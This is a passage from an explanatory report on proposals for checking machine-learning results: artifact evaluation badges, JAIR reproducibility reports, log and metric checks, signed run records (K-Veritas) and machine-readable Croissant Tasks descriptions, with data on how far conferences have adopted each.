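Chris Drummond, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, disputes the premise that verification depends on released code. In *Replicability Is Not Reproducibility* (2009), he uses the two terms in roughly the opposite way to Pineau and colleagues, so "replicability" means running the same experiment again. He thinks this has little scientific value, because an identical rerun repeats any mistakes in the original. In his view, confidence in a claim grows when people reach it by different methods. In a later paper, *Reproducible Research: A Minority Opinion* (2018), he argues that making authors publish their code would take more effort than it is worth and rests on a narrow idea of how science works.

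Drummond is right that the Nairobi group's new experiment teaches more than the Toronto group's rerun, but published code has uses beyond reruns. Researchers used it to find the leakage in the civil war papers, and Schaeffer's team used it to run a fairer test of min-p. Independent experiments also take far more work than reusing code, and there are few volunteers to check 12,000 new papers a year.

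Researchers seem to care more about reproducibility than they used to. Thomson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 149 researchers in language processing and machine learning in 2022 and again in 2024. Jinnath and Zhao summarise the survey as finding that attitudes to reproducibility were gradually improving but that significant barriers remained. Such surveys tend to attract people who already care about the subject, and it is easier to support reproducibility than to document work well. While attitudes were improving, the share of papers with working code levelled off, and many authors continued to fill in their checklists carelessly.

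## Proposals for conferences to check results themselves

Checklists and code policies rely on authors to describe their own work accurately. Several researchers want conferences to have someone else check the evidence, as some venues in other areas of computer science already do. Their proposals differ mainly in what authors would submit, from a complete software package to a file of predictions or a signed record of a single run.

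### Artifact evaluation and badges

An artifact is anything released with a paper that helps others check it, such as code, data or trained weights. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE set up a committee to evaluate artifacts in 2011, and many conferences on software, systems and security have since done the same. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, describe how it works at a large computer systems conference where they chaired the committees:

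1. Once reviewers have accepted a paper, its authors may submit the artifact. They attach an appendix that lists the main claims, the hardware and software needed, and the experiment behind each claim.
2. Evaluators, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, check that they can open and start everything. They can ask the authors for fixes without revealing their names.
3. They run the experiments on their own machines, on a cloud service or, if nothing else will do, remotely on the authors' machines.
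4. About three evaluators per artifact agree on which badges to award. "Available" means that the files are in a permanent archive, "Functional" that the software is documented and runs, and "Reproduced" that the evaluators obtained the main results themselves.

EuroSys accepted 293 papers from 2021 to 2025, and 165 of them had artifacts submitted for evaluation. The committees awarded 161 Available badges, 136 Functional badges and 75 Reproduced badges, so evaluators reproduced the main results of 26% of accepted papers. D'Elia and colleagues write in their introduction that around 50% of accepted papers are considered reproducible, but their own counts support that figure only if "reproducible" means that the software runs.

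The other 74% didn't necessarily fail, since many authors never applied for the Reproduced badge. In most years about three quarters of those who applied got it, but in 2023 the rate fell to 40%. The chairs blame long experiments, scarce hardware and badly packaged files.

Checking results takes a lot of people. At EuroSys in 2025, more than 90 evaluators had about 20 days to check 45 artifacts. If the same share of that year's 5,290 NeurIPS papers had taken part, with three evaluators per artifact and two artifacts per evaluator, NeurIPS would have needed about 4,200 evaluators, a fifth as many as it had reviewers. It would also have needed graphics cards to run the artifacts. D'Elia and colleagues say that machine learning has made hardware a bigger problem, and that several artifacts could be evaluated only on the authors' own machines.

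Evaluators catch missing files, broken installations and undocumented steps. Some found that authors had accidentally deleted important scripts while tidying up for the final release. But evaluators test only the claims that the authors chose to list. If the Lisbon group left its shaky experiment on insects out of the appendix, the paper could still get all three badges. At EuroSys, evaluators sometimes asked why an important part of a paper was missing, and the chairs didn't know the subject well enough to settle the question. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that the paper's reviewers write down which results they expect the artifact to support.

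Rerunning a paper's code also repeats any data leakage. According to Keita and Homan, a badge for working code shows that a program can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. This criticism is fair for the Functional badge, but less so for the Reproduced badge.

It isn't clear that these committees change what authors do. Keita and Homan cite a 2023 study by Olszewski and others of nearly 750 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences over a decade. The study found that 40% of the papers had artifacts, and 44% of those artifacts ran. Introducing evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to either figure. One likely reason is that evaluation is usually voluntary and happens after acceptance, so it mostly attracts authors who would have shared their code anyway.

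D'Elia and colleagues propose that conferences eventually make some artifact evaluation compulsory, starting with availability. They think reproduction is too much to demand of every paper. USENIX Security already requires authors to make artifacts available unless they have a compelling reason not to.

### JAIR's badges and reports

A journal has more time than a conference and can attach a later finding to an old paper. *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024) sets out four measures for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), where Helmert was editor-in-chief. Authors must complete a checklist, and the journal encourages abstracts with labelled sections for objectives, methods and results. The other two measures involve outside checks.

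JAIR has four badges. "Open data" and "open source" are for papers whose data and code, respectively, are in a suitable public archive. The open-source badge also covers the code for competing methods, as far as possible, which recommender-system papers often leave out. "Reproducible research" requires both of these badges and satisfactory answers on the rest of the checklist. The paper's ordinary reviewers confirm or dispute the authors' answers, and the editor decides. Nobody has to run the code for these three badges, so they are judgements about documentation.

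JAIR gives a paper the "Independently reproduced" badge when a reproducibility report confirms its findings, and the editors can withdraw the badge if a later report contradicts the first. Anyone without a conflict of interest can redo the work in any JAIR paper, however old, and submit a report. The original authors get four weeks to respond, and JAIR publishes their response with the report and links both to the paper. The NeurIPS track does not guarantee a published response or a link to the paper.

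The scheme's weak point is the supply of volunteers. A report takes as much work as any replication, and JAIR accepts reports only on its own papers. The editors also expected the reports to get few citations. They considered a separate journal to protect JAIR's citation average but decided that this would send the wrong signal. Their article announces the scheme, so it gives no evidence of how many people have used it.

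### Checking logs and scores

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, who counted how many papers have usable code, doubt that conferences will ever require everyone to release it. They therefore propose two checks that don't need the training code. Authors would submit the material for these checks with the paper, so the results could affect acceptance.

For the log check, authors attach the records that most training software can already produce, including curves of the score during training. Reviewers compare these records with the paper. If the Lisbon paper reports 94% but the curve levels off at 92%, the authors have to explain the difference.

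For the metric check, authors submit the model's saved outputs and the short program that scores them. The Lisbon group would submit its predictions for 10,000 test photographs, for example, and one reviewer would run the program to check whether 9,400 are right. This catches copying mistakes, errors in the scoring code and unusual definitions of accuracy, and the reviewer doesn't need a graphics card.

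Five experienced reviewers tried the metric check. A short script took them about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one with a custom measure took 45 to 60 minutes. Having one person check each of the 40,458 papers reviewed at ICLR 2027 would add about 11% to the reviewing time, assuming an hour per check and three hours per review. That seems manageable, but the checks could take longer in practice because Hicsonmez and colleagues prepared the example scripts themselves, and thousands of hurried authors would write less tidy ones. The researchers didn't time the log check.

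Reviewers would rate the material as consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent, and the conference would publish the rating. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data is private or a benchmark's organisers keep the test answers hidden. Copyright wouldn't be grounds for an exemption, because reviewers already promise confidentiality.

Both checks are easy to cheat. A dishonest group could edit the file of predictions until 9,400 matched the labels, and the scoring program would not detect it. An honest group whose test photographs had leaked into its training data would also pass, since its model did get 94% of them right. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and argue that their scheme would reduce mistakes and make fraud harder to excuse. The first benefit is more convincing, because an author who has to package the scoring program for a stranger will probably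 find some errors while doing so.

### Signing a run as it happens

Logs prove little if the author can edit them. Keita and Homan want conferences to require "nonrepudiable" results, a term from computer security for a record that its maker can't later alter or deny. They have built a system for this called K-Veritas, which works as follows:

1. The author types "kveritas run" in front of the usual command for starting an experiment.
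2. A recording program copies everything the experiment prints, picks out the scores, and regularly notes how hard the processor, memory and graphics card are working.
3. It calculates a hash of each source file before and after the run. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string.
4. When the run ends, the recorder condenses the whole record into a single 64-character hash and sends only that to an outside service. The service never receives the data or the scores.
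5. The service signs the hash with a secret key that the author doesn't have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signed report.

Suppose the Lisbon group's run printed 93.4% and somebody changes the report to 94.0%. The report's hash no longer matches the signature, so the check fails. If the group changes the number only in the paper, the conference can see that it differs from the report. The service also registers each run when it ends, including runs that crash, so if a group tried five seeds and kept the best one, its report would show all five runs.

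Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a limit on the probability of a successful forgery:

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here R is the recorder's original record, R\* is the record a cheat presents, and σ\* is the signature on R\*. Verify equals 1 when the signature passes the check. The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so a cheat has practically no chance of swapping the record afterwards. The scheme is weaker at ensuring that R is a truthful record of a real experiment, which the formula doesn't cover.

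The recorder takes its scores from whatever the program prints. A program that only prints "accuracy 94%" would show almost no activity on the graphics card, which K-Veritas can flag. But the program could train any model for two hours and then print 94%. Keita and Homan reply that somebody who does this has done most of the work of real research. That is hard to accept, since running a computer for two hours takes no ideas and very little effort. The source code in the signed package is a better safeguard because a reader could find the trick there, although authors may withhold files.

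Keita and Homan concede that a cheat with full control of the computer can go further and feed the recorder false readings. The outside service would apparently still sign an invented record, because it receives only the hash. Keita and Homan hope to close this gap with hardware security features. They also admit that runs made without the recorder leave no trace, and that a stolen key would let a thief sign anything.

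Even a perfect version would not fix leakage or untuned baselines, because it targets fabrication, which seems to be rarer than other bad practices. A review of surveys that Keita and Homan cite found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. People under-report both, but the questionable practices are the bigger worry for most readers of a results table.

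K-Veritas had 43 public records by October 2026. One covers a training run of 2 hours 23 minutes, during which the graphics card peaked at 99% of capacity. Another covers a 1.8-second evaluation, with a note that there was too little activity to judge. Keita and Homan want conferences to start by offering a badge and to make signed records compulsory within three to eight years. They have an obvious interest in this, though they say any system with the same properties would do and an independent non-profit should run the standard.

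### Descriptions that software can follow

A checker who wants to repeat an evaluation usually has to piece together its details from several pages of prose. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors also describe the evaluation in a machine-readable file, with fixed fields for the input data, the expected output, the model or code, the computing environment, and the measures and their values. The file format extends Croissant, which describes datasets.

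The format describes a problem and its solutions in separate files. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models covering 57 subjects, the problem file identifies the questions, requires each answer to be A, B, C or D, and sets accuracy as the measure. Each solution file points to the problem and adds a particular model and its score, such as 25.9%. Software can check that a solution includes everything required, and an AI agent can write a new program from the description and run the evaluation again. Testing a claim with newly written code is replication, though Benjelloun and colleagues call it "conceptual reproducibility".

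They tried it on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025. An agent first turned each paper into a task file. It captured 97.4% of the relevant details on average, missing three hyperparameters in one paper. An agent then wrote the evaluation code from scratch, working from either the task file or the paper's PDF, with at most three prompts from a person.

| Source given to the agent | Measures implemented correctly, average of five papers | NOVA, a benchmark of brain scans |
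|---|---|---|
| Task file | 97.1% | 85.7% |
| PDF | 90% | 50% |

The whole difference comes from one paper, NOVA. The agent scored 100% either way on the other four, so the trial is weak evidence that the format helps. Human experts judged whether the code was right, and the agent tested only one model per paper. Benjelloun and colleagues present the trial as a test of feasibility.

The format could catch missing details, and false scores if someone runs the evaluation. It can't catch a flaw that authors describe accurately, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data. So far it also does little for a paper like the Lisbon group's, whose main claim is about a training method, because Benjelloun and colleagues have focused on evaluations and say that training is much harder to describe. They think the format will probably need a mandate from leading conferences to be widely adopted.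 NeurIPS has set a precedent by requiring Croissant files for submissions to its dataset tracks.

### What machine-learning conferences have adopted

| Scheme | Who checks | Effort for the checkers | What can get through | Use at machine-learning conferences by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact evaluation | A committee that runs the code | One to three artifacts each, over about three weeks | Leakage, weak baselines, claims left off the authors' list | MLSys and CAIS, voluntary and after acceptance |
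| JAIR's badges and reports | Reviewers, then any independent team | Extra reviewing for a badge, a full study for a report | Faults in the experiment, unless a report exposes them | None (JAIR is a journal) |
| Log check | Reviewers | Not measured | Forged logs, leakage | None |
| Metric check | One reviewer, who runs the scoring program | 5 to 60 minutes | Forged predictions, leakage | None |
| Signed run records | Software | Almost none | Invented scores from a real run, unrecorded runs, leakage | None |
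| Croissant Tasks | An AI agent, with some human help | Up to three prompts per paper in the trial, plus expert review | Leakage, faults in training | None |

None of the largest machine-learning conferences has adopted any of the six. CVPR came closest to a log check in 2026, when it let authors upload training logs, but only to show how much computing they had used. IJCAI reviewers rate how reproducible a paper is, but they base the rating on the description in the paper and don't have to read the supplementary material.

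Smaller conferences have gone further by evaluating artifacts. MLSys, which covers the computer systems behind machine learning, has a separate committee for this, although D'Elia and colleagues write that machine-learning venues have no artifact evaluation. It uses the same kinds of badge as EuroSys, and the outcome doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted. ACM CAIS, a conference on AI systems, set up a similar scheme in 2026 with its *Call for Artifacts*.

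The organisers of AutoML, a conference on automating the design of machine-learning models, made checking reproducibility part of the review process. Their paper *Introducing Reproducibility Reviews* argues that researchers have many incentives to publish the next paper but few to make the last one reproducible, so authors should have to do that work to get published. The organisers invited dedicated reproducibility reviewers so that ordinary reviewers wouldn't have to do the checks, which are optional for reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR.
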